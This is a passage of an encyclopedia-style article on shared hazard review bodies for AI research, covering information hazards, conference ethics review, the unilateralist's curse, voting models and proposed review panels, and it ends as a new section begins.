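# Shared hazard review bodies and clearinghouses for AI research

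## Hazardous AI research and who decides on its publication now

Shared hazard review bodies are standing groups, outside any single organization, that assess whether research from several organizations could help people do serious harm, and advise on how to release it. Biology and computer security have institutions of this kind, but in AI research they exist mainly as proposals. These take four forms: review panels, clearinghouses for sensitive manuscripts, disclosure escrow and reporting channels. All four would rely on advice and agreement rather than binding rules. At present, whoever holds a result decides whether to publish it. This is usually the author and sometimes the author's employer, though a conference may have a say late in the process.

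### Information hazards and dual-use research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He also described idea hazards, where a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, even without details. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that somebody will replicate it.

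Dual-use research is meant to be beneficial, but others could use it to cause harm. The European Union's definition covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. It fits AI research poorly because people can also misuse that research for non-military purposes, such as fraud. For research on language technology, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, proposed a definition based on intent, which covers the malicious reuse of research artefacts whose makers meant no harm. It excludes unintended harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools whose main use is harmful. The first exclusion matters here because much of what conferences call ethics review concerns bias, privacy and consent.

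Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone adapted Bostrom's scheme to machine learning. In a paper on synthetic media, meaning computer-generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, distinguished three types of hazard by what the research puts into the world:

- A product hazard is software that someone can use for harm directly, such as a ready-made hacking tool. It mostly helps people with little skill or only a weak motive.
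- A data hazard is detailed information or output that someone could put to harmful use, such as an easy nuclear blueprint, or the code and training data for harmful software. It helps people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers.
- An attention hazard directs people towards a harmful possibility they had overlooked, for instance that a cloned voice would make a telephone scam more convincing.

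The remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet about voice cloning limits the attention hazard, but telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried. Ovadya and Whittlestone also observed that nobody can take a capability back once it has become easy to use and has proved profitable to criminals. They cited Face2Face, a method for altering a person's facial expressions in video in real time, which nobody had made into an easy-to-use product in the three years it had existed. A lack of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe, since it may only mean that nobody has made it easy to use yet.

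Ovadya and Whittlestone sort an author's options for releasing research by content, timing and audience. The content can range from a fully working system, through source code, training data and trained models, to a paper with more or less detail. The author can release it at once, on a fixed date, in stages of increasing power, or after an event such as another group publishing the same technique, or can hold it back and reassess the risk every couple of months. The audience may be the public, people whose requests the author approves individually, people with a recognized safety clearance, or a trusted community with a shared repository.

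In a companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out that most laboratories already withhold, at least sometimes, something another group would need to replicate their work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. They saw the main drawback of restriction as the risk that a few wealthy groups could end up controlling how the technology develops. Sceptics add that another group will probably release the same thing anyway. Supporters of restriction reply that a delay can still help if defenders use the time.

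### Three test cases

Three invented cases will serve to try out each mechanism.

In case A, a university group uses an AI model to design biological sequences and finds that some dangerous ones pass the safety screen that DNA-synthesis companies run on their customers' orders. The companies can patch the screen once they know about the gap. The group has a clear reason to delay publishing the full paper until the patch is in place, because before then it would mainly help an attacker. After that, it would help other people build better screens.

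In case B, a team finds a way to train powerful AI models at a small fraction of the present cost. There is no patch, no supplier to warn and no single victim. The method would help hospitals and small laboratories, but also anyone who wants a capable model without a large company's safeguards. Cheaper training is one of the field's ordinary aims, so case B is an example of what Ovadya and Whittlestone called the conflation problem, in which the thing researchers are trying to achieve may itself be open to misuse. Holding the method back delays its spread, but it's not clear what anyone would do with the extra time, or when the delay should end.

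In case C, a company testing an unreleased model discovers that the model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. There may be no paper, but the company still has to decide whom to tell and how much. Rival companies may have models with the same capability and not know it, and governments may want to prepare. A public announcement would reach them, but everyone else would also learn that a model can do this.

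### The author

For most academic work, the author decides whether to publish and can post a preprint (a version of the paper put online before peer review) without consulting anybody about hazards. Universities have review boards for research on people, but these protect the participants in a study. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) notes that risks to society as a whole fall outside the boards' focus. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which the paper also mentions, applies earlier, when researchers seek funding. It requires AI researchers to name the risks their project poses to society and explain how they will reduce them.

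It is hard to say how seriously authors take the job. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners in language technology between April and June 2022. Of the respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The next largest, 22.7%, relied on choosing tasks they believed were hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. Just 48 of the 256 people who opened the survey completed it, nearly all of them from Europe and North America, and the survey predates the wide public use of chatbots. It is enough to show that some authors decide with little help, but not how many.

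Even a careful author can miss a hazard, because two papers that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, and the teams behind them may not know about each other. If several teams reach the same method, the least worried team can decide for all of them by publishing it, a tendency known as the unilateralist's curse.

### The conference

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main venues for machine-learning research, and its ethics process is among the more developed. Under the handbook for its 2026 main track (NeurIPS, 2026), a submission can be flagged for a possible breach of the conference's code of ethics by reviewers or by area chairs, who manage the reviewing of a batch of papers. Ethics reviewers then comment on the flagged paper but cannot reject it. The program chairs, who run the whole process, can reject a paper on ethical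 grounds in extreme cases.

The ethics reviewers are volunteers. NeurIPS (2026) asked people to nominate themselves, review up to five papers each, and work in either a main period from 6 to 20 July or an emergency period that ran to 13 August. The reviewers advise on risks and recommend revisions that authors could make.

By then the paper may have been public for months as a preprint, which rejection would not remove. NeurIPS permits preprints but tells reviewers not to look for them, so that authors stay anonymous. Ethics reviews generally follow the same double-blind procedure, so an ethics reviewer could weigh whether a method is too dangerous to describe in full without knowing that the full description is already online.

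The rules fit the test cases unevenly. Case A falls under a provision that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owners. That works well when there is one owner with a procedure, but a university group that has found a gap in a screen used by many companies would have to work out whom to contact, and in what order. For case B, the form has a box marked "safety and security", but the ethics reviewers might never receive the paper, because the handbook's example of a problem too clear to need ethics review is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. Reviewers take that problem straight to the area chair, and the available remedies are a revision or a rejection with encouragement to submit to another conference.

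Other venues have similar flags with somewhat different standards. The 2026 review form of the International Conference on Machine Learning, which appears in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has a box for inappropriate applications and impact, with human-rights concerns as the example. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which apply to research on language technology, define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of that research. A cheaper training method would probably pass such a test easily, because researchers routinely look for one.

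Ethics review also depends on somebody flagging the paper. At NeurIPS in 2023, reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.77% (NeurIPS, 2023). Of the 395 papers flagged in the main track, 76 were flagged for inappropriate potential applications and impact, the category closest to misuse, compared with 122 for discrimination, bias and fairness. In interviews about security and privacy conferences for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), researchers worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethical problems, so that some papers never reach the ethics committee. Two doubted that mandatory ethics sections were worth the effort, since few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

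The best evidence on whether a flag changes the research comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They then traced flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and found 446 that reappeared in public in a later version. In 83% of these, the methods and procedures at issue stayed the same. Authors had changed nothing observable that bore on the concern in 217 papers, and had mainly changed how they wrote about it in 153. In the remaining 76, authors made changes such as adding safety evaluations, removing identifying details or restricting access to data.

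Nishi and colleagues attribute much of this to timing. When reviewers first see a paper, the authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and finished most of the experiments. After a rejection, the original reviewers lose their leverage, and the next conference's reviewers may never hear of the concern. The 83% covers ethics flags of every kind, most of which probably have nothing to do with misuse, and it misses projects that authors dropped because of a flag. It is also an imperfect measure for hazardous research, since an author could leave the method unchanged and still publish less of it. However, the study did count changes to access or release, and authors seldom made them.

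### The laboratory

Companies can review research before anyone outside sees it, which solves the timing problem. Google said in 2019 that it reviews the potential for abuse before releasing its research, considering the scale of benefit and harm, how unusual the work is and what could reduce the risk. Whittlestone and Ovadya quoted that statement as one of the most notable public positions of its day. They discussed it alongside OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 over concerns about malicious use. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a bid for publicity. Outsiders had little evidence for judging which view was right. Any internal review raises the same difficulty, because a company can cite misuse as its reason for withholding a commercially valuable result. Srikumar and colleagues also recorded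 concerns about the lack of transparency in corporate review.

Companies now have more formal procedures for dangerous capabilities. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks set out how a company will test its most capable models and respond to the results. The closest real counterpart to case C in the paper is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment in April 2026, and two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS, did their own evaluations. Important sections of the risk report remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues still considered this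 the most cooperative disclosure regime observable at the time. Some of the redactions may be proper, since a full account of a dangerous capability is itself a hazard. But the company that built the model decides what to redact, and readers can't tell whether it removed something for safety or for its own convenience.

### Four ways of sharing the decision

Researchers have proposed parts of the alternative since at least 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that outside experts assess research when its authors ask. They also listed computer security's coordination centres, which manage the disclosure of software flaws, as one model worth copying. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a confidential panel to examine evidence too sensitive to publish. The table sets out the four main mechanisms in their general form, though individual proposals differ in the details.

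| Mechanism | What goes in | When | Who judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review panel | A manuscript or release plan, with the evidence behind it | Before publication, when authors, a laboratory or a conference ask | People from several organizations, chosen to suit the case | A recommendation on what to release, when and to whom |
| Clearinghouse | Sensitive manuscripts and findings from anyone in the field | Before publication, at any time of year | Permanent staff, with outside specialists as needed | An assessment for the authors, and the relevant details for those who need them |
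| Disclosure escrow | The hazardous part of the research, with conditions for its release | Before or alongside publication of the rest | The depositor agrees the conditions; the holder checks whether a date, event or request meets them | Release to the public or to vetted people, or continued storage |
| Reporting channel | A report of a dangerous capability, flaw or incident, with or without a paper | As soon as someone finds the problem | A coordinator, who sorts reports and forwards them | A warning to the people who can act on it, and perhaps a later public notice |

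The mechanisms can work together. In case A, a coordinator could alert the synthesis companies while a panel advised the university group on its paper, and an escrow holder could keep the sequences for vetted researchers. Case C would more likely begin with a report, because the company may never write a manuscript for a panel to read.

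## The argument for deciding together

The case for a shared review body depends on five premises:

1. Some AI research can do enough harm that it matters whether anyone publishes it.
2. One release is enough to spread it.
3. Laboratories that decide separately will release harmful results too often.
4. A group that pools its judgement will make fewer mistakes.
5. The laboratories that hold such results will take part.

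If any one of them fails, the argument is much weaker. Even a very accurate panel would have little to do if publication usually helped defenders, and its accuracy would hardly matter if the least careful laboratory refused to join.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The clearest examples of harmful results are biological. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if an AI model had expert-level skill in virology, releasing its weights (the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour) could let non-experts engineer catastrophic weapons.

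One more publication may make little difference when similar results are already available, but this is mainly a reason for a review body to concentrate on results that have no close substitute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it changes risk compared with what closed models and other technologies already allow. That change can be small. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. Holding back another model of the same ability would protect very little.

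A more serious objection is that publication also helps defenders. In computer security, disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because the vendor can then fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the same holds for AI research. Their answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether defenders can absorb it, and whether there is an adequate defence that people can put in place. A software vendor can send one patch to every user, but there is no comparable fix for people's willingness to believe a cloned voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research could be a net negative for security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh benefits outside security, so a paper that does badly by their test could still be worth publishing.

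*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns some of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors into a mathematical model of releasing a dual-use AI model. Restriction delays only people who lack another route to the same capability. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign equivalent, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software have to wait. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need 1.43 years, so restriction puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Opportunistic criminals, however, usually have no substitute, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

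Commey's model also covers the obvious compromise for case A, which is to tell defenders first and publish later. This gives defenders a head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the publication date. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

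Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers three months (μ = 0.5, λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly help. In the paper's baseline, defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, and the same window succeeds about 70% of the time. In case A, how quickly the synthesis companies updated their screens would matter more than how many months the university group agreed to wait.

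Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and the share for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how wide a range of assumptions the model covered. The exercise is more useful for identifying what reviewers need to estimate than for choosing a release policy.

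There is little direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that well-meant defensive research may add to the risk. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) examined 1,162 citations in 16 overview papers and found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. That suggests defences may lag behind published attacks, but defenders also learn about weaknesses from attack papers. It seems fair to accept that some results do more harm than good when published in full and immediately, but reviewers can't identify them by topic alone and would have to ask who gains from each one.

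### One release, or many small ones?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible, and notes that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A published method is just as hard to withdraw, although readers may need skill and computing power to use it.

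The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that researchers can always publish later but can't take a publication back. This favours caution, but she also warned against taking it too far. Nobody can foresee every misuse, so the same reasoning would justify withholding almost anything. Irreversibility is a good reason to check research before release, but a much weaker reason to withhold it indefinitely.

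The danger may also come from several releases rather than one. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed four difficulties with reducing harm by limiting access to research, three of which apply here. In the slow drip problem, a field advances gradually and nobody can say which step made it dangerous. If the method in case B had arrived as ten papers, each cutting the cost of training by a fifth, the total saving would be nearly 90%, yet a panel would probably have passed all ten. The other two that apply are the composition problem, where papers that are harmless alone become dangerous together, and the conflation problem, which case B illustrates.

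A shared body could do better than a lone author on slow drip and composition, because it might see the whole series of papers or both halves of a dangerous pair. But it would see only what authors submit, and they have little reason to submit work that looks harmless. Extra reviewers help much less with conflation, because the harmful and beneficial uses depend on the same method. Ovadya and Whittlestone reply that careful release could reduce harm substantially without solving these problems, if it slowed the rate at which people misused the technology. For case B, this would justify a delay only if somebody had a defence to prepare.

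### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several groups independently reach the same hazardous result, and each wants to do what is best for everyone. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing is slightly wrong. If publication would do more harm than good, most of the groups will probably realize this, but the result will still come out if just one of them is too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if the groups are unselfish and have no general bias towards publishing, because they decide separately and make ordinary errors.

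Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it, because they believed secrecy was preventing public scrutiny of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake. But the four governments' restraint could keep the mechanism secret only until someone else worked it out and disagreed about keeping it secret.

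If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful result, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues considered three kinds of remedy. First, the groups can share their evidence and reasoning, although this is awkward when the evidence is itself the hazard, and people may still disagree after reading all of it. Second, they can discount their own optimism, as sensible bidders do at an auction because the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. In one version of the model, four groups acting separately should each publish only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero, whereas a single group could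 publish at any estimate above zero. Third, they can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote of those able to publish. A shared review body would combine this third remedy with the sharing of evidence.

Perhaps thoughtful laboratories can manage without a shared review body. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a laboratory's decision whether to publish only matters if every other laboratory has stayed silent. Their silence suggests that they judged the result to be harmful, so a rational laboratory should doubt its own favourable impression. But if every laboratory reasons this way and stays silent whatever its impression, nobody can learn anything from the silence. The stable solution is for each laboratory with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, which is about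 15% of the time if there are 15 laboratories whose impressions are right 75% of the time.

By the post's formulas, rational caution lowers the chance that a harmful paper comes out from 99% to about 43%. If the laboratories talked to each other and took a majority vote, the chance would fall below 2%. The calculation behind rational caution also requires each laboratory to know roughly how many others have the result.

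Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) accepted the theory but argued that existing institutions often keep the problem manageable. A chemist competing with many others should submit a promising malaria drug for further testing even if it shows signs of side effects, because that testing is designed to catch them. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and future AI fits all three categories. Publishing an AI method also differs from submitting a drug for testing, because nobody has to test the method for misuse before other people can use it.

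Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who defied the consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have done much good, and that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour mavericks, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have been useful when scholars deferred too much to authority. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so it probably needs less encouragement to act alone. The historical record is still a good reason to restrict shared review to a narrow class of hazardous results and leave unpopular research alone.

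### Voting, and the danger of blocking too much

Pooling judgement works because independent errors tend to cancel out. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that if each voter is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If five judges each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time.

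The table compares several ways of deciding. It assumes that each laboratory has a 10% chance of misjudging a result, whether the result is harmful or harmless, and that everyone who votes follows the outcome. The 10% figure is illustrative.

| Who decides | Harmful result gets out | Harmless result is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories, each alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five laboratories by majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
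| Five laboratories, any of which can block release | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five laboratories by majority vote, with a sixth deciding alone | 11% | 0.09% |
| Any of these, if all rely on the same evidence and it misleads them 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

Voting doesn't help when all the judges are misled by the same evidence. Real panels would fall between this case and full independence. If half of each laboratory's 10% error came from shared evidence, five laboratories deciding alone would release a harmful result 27.5% of the time, and a majority vote would do so 5.1% of the time. Adding more judges like these could not reduce the risk below the 5% they share. Reviewers who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers may make the same mistakes. Having them write down their views before they meet would help a little.

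Voting also helps less when the question is hard. Five independent judges who each err 40% of the time would still reach the wrong majority decision 32% of the time. Individual error rates that high could easily occur in case B, where nobody has much experience of what cheaper training would lead to.

The opposite mistake is to block work that is harmless or protective. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, citing the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. If any of five panel members can stop a paper, a harmless one has a 41% chance of being withheld. In case A, a mistaken permanent block would keep the gap from researchers who could build better screens. A panel may also lean towards caution because people will blame it for a paper that criminals use but may never notice a defence that nobody built. A majority rule and a deadline for each decision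 would limit the damage.

The result also depends on who votes. A vote among the groups able to publish is likely to favour release, because researchers who considered the work too dangerous may have stopped doing it and so no longer be able to publish. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of including outside experts or the people a decision would affect, but leave the question open.

Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that an established process recognized as legitimate could also ease their worry that restriction would concentrate power, because laboratories would find it harder to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for restriction. A panel made up only of the largest laboratories would be poorly placed to ease that worry.

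### Laboratories that stay outside

The vote in the table reduces the risk of a harmful release to 0.9%, but a single outside laboratory with the same result raises it back to about 11%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the outside laboratory's 10% chance of error, so making the panel more accurate would barely change it. With two laboratories outside, the risk would be about 20%. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, and note that those who ignore an agreement may gain a competitive advantage over those who keep it.

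The 2019 dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2 shows that voluntary restraint can spread but also fail. According to Crootof, the developers of a similar model, Grover, withheld their largest version partly because of OpenAI's argument for restraint. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to release it, but held it back to help establish responsible norms. His restraint could not stop another team from releasing its own replication, OpenGPT-2, before OpenAI had released the full model. The company AI21 Labs justified releasing a model by saying it was equivalent in size to versions of Grover and GPT-2 that were already public. The least restrictive release can therefore also become the standard for everyone else.

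The common argument that withholding is pointless because another group will publish anyway is weaker for a shared body than for a single author, since the body's members may include most of the groups likely to publish. Even if one of six laboratories refuses to join, a vote among the other five reduces the risk from 47% to 11%. Withholding also gives defenders time if the remaining laboratory reaches the result months later.

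Bostrom and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a participant wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. They see some reason to exclude this participant, since it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. But the laboratory that a review body excludes might be the one whose evidence the panel most needs.

Participation is easiest to imagine in case C, where only a few companies may be able to build a model with the dangerous capability, and they know who their competitors are. In case B, any competent research group might have the idea, so the panel would not know whom to invite.

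## Review panels drawn from several organizations

A review panel is a group of people from several organizations who judge a particular piece of research and recommend how to release it. The authors, their employer or a conference can ask for this advice, and they are usually free to ignore it.

Researchers and non-profit groups have proposed at least six bodies of roughly this kind for AI since 2019, though several would operate within a single university, conference or company. The two with the most detailed procedures are a board that would review requests to use AI models and a committee that would approve decisions to withhold research. Neither would normally read a dangerous paper that its author was willing to publish.

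### How a panel differs from existing boards

A company's internal review board consists mainly of its own employees, who answer to the company whose work they are judging. The AI laboratory DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, notes that outsiders often can't tell whether company reviews consider the wider effects on society.

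*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) summarizes the American rules for boards that review human-subjects research. A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, including one with no connection to the institution, and must exclude anyone whose conflict of interest would prevent a fair review. Its members check that the risks to participants are reasonable and that participants give informed consent. Researchers who skip the review may face a charge of misconduct. A review panel for hazardous AI research would instead consider risks to people who never took part in the study, and researchers who skipped its review would face no such penalty.

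Conference ethics reviewers come from many organizations and comment on particular papers, but usually too late to change the research. The Partnership on AI argues that ordinary peer reviewers can judge whether authors have thought seriously about the consequences of their work, but that weighing those consequences and finding ways to reduce the risks takes different expertise.

### A board for requests to use models

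In May 2022, AI developers disagreed widely about how much to share with outside researchers. Meta and the research group EleutherAI favoured broad release, OpenAI let the public query its models through an online interface, and Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models without giving outsiders access to them. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected to each developer setting its policy alone, because one developer could do great harm by releasing a dangerous model, and each would have to learn from its own mistakes what another already knew.

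They proposed a review board for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many different tasks. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal with the goals of the project, the type of access it needs and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
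3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal and can put questions to the researcher.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The proposal would be only two or three pages long. The chairs would assign it to at least three board members, including one from the developer. These members would judge its scientific merit, its importance and the quality of its ethics statement. They could also negotiate the type of access, so a researcher who asked for a model's weights might settle for running tests through an interface, which the developer can monitor and switch off.

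The developer could ignore the recommendation, but the wider community would know that it had. This publicity is the board's only sanction. It would probably work better when a developer refused access to a critic the board supported, because the board could explain the disagreement in public, than when a developer approved a project the board considered dangerous, because the board might have to keep its reasons to itself. Liang and colleagues recommend openness unless there is a compelling reason for confidentiality, and leave the board to decide whether proposals and reviews should be public.

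Confidentiality would also slow the board's other task, developing shared norms, because other developers can learn from its decisions only if they can read them. Liang and colleagues wanted these norms to grow out of a series of decisions, each about a particular researcher, purpose and model, since concrete cases are easier to reason about than general policies.

Researchers would have a reason to come to the board because they could gain access to a model, and developers would get outside help with studying their systems. An author has less reason to submit a finished manuscript to a review panel, since the author can expect mainly delay, perhaps followed by advice to publish less.

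The board reviews requests for access, and the five steps end when the researcher gets it, so nobody on the board has to see the resulting paper. But Liang and colleagues count publishing a paper as a form of release, and point out that a well-resourced group might be able to rebuild a model from a sufficiently detailed paper. A developer could close part of this gap by requiring researchers, as a condition of access, to show the board any hazardous findings before they publish. That wouldn't cover people who use their own models.

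The board also does not remove the unilateralist's curse, because an overconfident developer can still go ahead alone. It does let developers pool evidence and hear objections, which may correct some mistakes. Liang and colleagues expect that discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind.

### A committee that has to justify secrecy

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a code under which AI safety researchers publish their methods, data and models unless doing so would be hazardous. A committee would have to approve each restriction, because some researchers could use the exception to hide weak evidence if they decided for themselves when it applied.

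The committee includes at least the study's lead investigator, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the relevant field. When a company conducts the research and the necessary knowledge is proprietary, the company's safety team can replace the outside expert. The rules become stricter as more depends on the research. If the authors claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure, the committee needs a named reviewer from outside the organization. If people will use the claim to justify a deployment or governance decision, the committee needs standing members and recorded minutes.

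For less important claims, the safety reviewer must be independent of the study but apparently not of the company. All three committee members could therefore work for the same company, which would in effect make the committee an internal board.

The members complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
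- whether removing details, combining data or limiting access would reduce the risk
- how much to release, on a four-level scale from full publication to delayed release
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

The committee has a reason to refuse a restriction if any part of the case for it is missing, so publication is the default when nobody can describe the danger properly. This protects open research against vague fears, but it could favour publishing research that poses a new kind of hazard, because nobody can yet say who would misuse it or how much harm they would do.

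A public log lists each restriction with the level of release, the date for reconsideration, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members. Navaie wants individuals to sign so that they have a reason to be careful and a challenger knows whom to question. For the most consequential claims, the chair must also attest that the committee completed the form in good faith.

Anyone can then object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction is past its review date. An objection leads to a second review by a committee with at least half new members. Outsiders could easily spot an expired date or a list of signatories who all work together, but would find it much harder to show that the danger was exaggerated, because they would not have seen the material.

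A committee meets only when somebody proposes to withhold something, so it does not check decisions to publish. If several teams find the same hazardous method, the least worried team can publish it without calling a committee. The log might help if that team noticed that others had withheld something similar and asked why. But the entries would have to be specific enough for the team to recognize its own result, and other readers would learn something from them too.

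Nobody has yet shown that such committees make good decisions. Navaie tested a different part of the code, a scoring system for research practices, on eight well-known papers. A second person scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83% of 24 scores, which is modest evidence that people can apply the scoring system consistently. Navaie describes the code as a well-specified proposal that still needs trials with a conference, funder or laboratory.

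The committees would also ask for outside scrutiny that safety researchers seem unused to. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. The sample is tiny, and only one person coded the papers.

### The lead investigator's vote

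The most obvious weakness of Navaie's three-member committee is that the lead investigator sits on it, even though the committee exists to check whether researchers are using hazard as an excuse. Human-subjects boards follow the opposite principle. The Declaration of Helsinki, the international statement of ethics for medical research that Jordan quotes, requires a research ethics committee to be independent of the researcher and the sponsor.

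How much this matters depends on the voting rule, which Navaie doesn't give. Suppose a majority decides, and each independent reviewer has a 10% chance of misjudging a request, separately from the others. Suppose also that the lead investigator, who asked for the restriction, always votes for it. The table compares this committee with two alternatives.

| Who votes | Unnecessary restriction approved | Necessary restriction refused |
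|---|---|---|
| Lead investigator and two independent reviewers, by majority | 19% | 1% |
| Two independent reviewers, who must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Three independent reviewers, by majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If the lead investigator votes, one mistaken reviewer is enough to approve an unnecessary restriction. The committee would approve 19% of unnecessary restrictions, nearly seven times the rate with three independent reviewers. It would seldom refuse a restriction that was needed, so the arrangement might be acceptable if secrecy does much less harm than a dangerous release. But it would still be a poor safeguard against the abuse that Navaie set out to prevent.

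The problem reverses if a funder or someone else asks for the restriction and the lead investigator wants to publish. The restriction would then pass only if both independent reviewers voted against the investigator, and a necessary restriction would fail 19% of the time. If the vote had to be unanimous, the investigator could always block the restriction.

There is still a good reason for the lead investigator to attend. The Partnership on AI points out that researchers are the leading experts on their own work, and a committee that never spoke to them could easily misunderstand the method. The lead investigator could present the evidence and answer questions without voting, while a third independent reviewer took the seat, which would require one more reviewer per case. The same rule should apply on appeal, because the procedure doesn't bar the lead investigator from the second committee.

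The developer's seat on Liang and colleagues' board causes a different problem. The developer has the final say, so its vote adds little formal power. But if its reviewer persuades the others to recommend what the developer already wanted, the developer never has to reject their advice in public. The board would lose its only sanction without anyone noticing. The board could prevent this by publishing the independent reviewers' recommendation separately.

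### Panels for universities, conferences and companies

The other four proposals give fewer details about how a shared panel would judge a hazardous paper, but each adds something useful.

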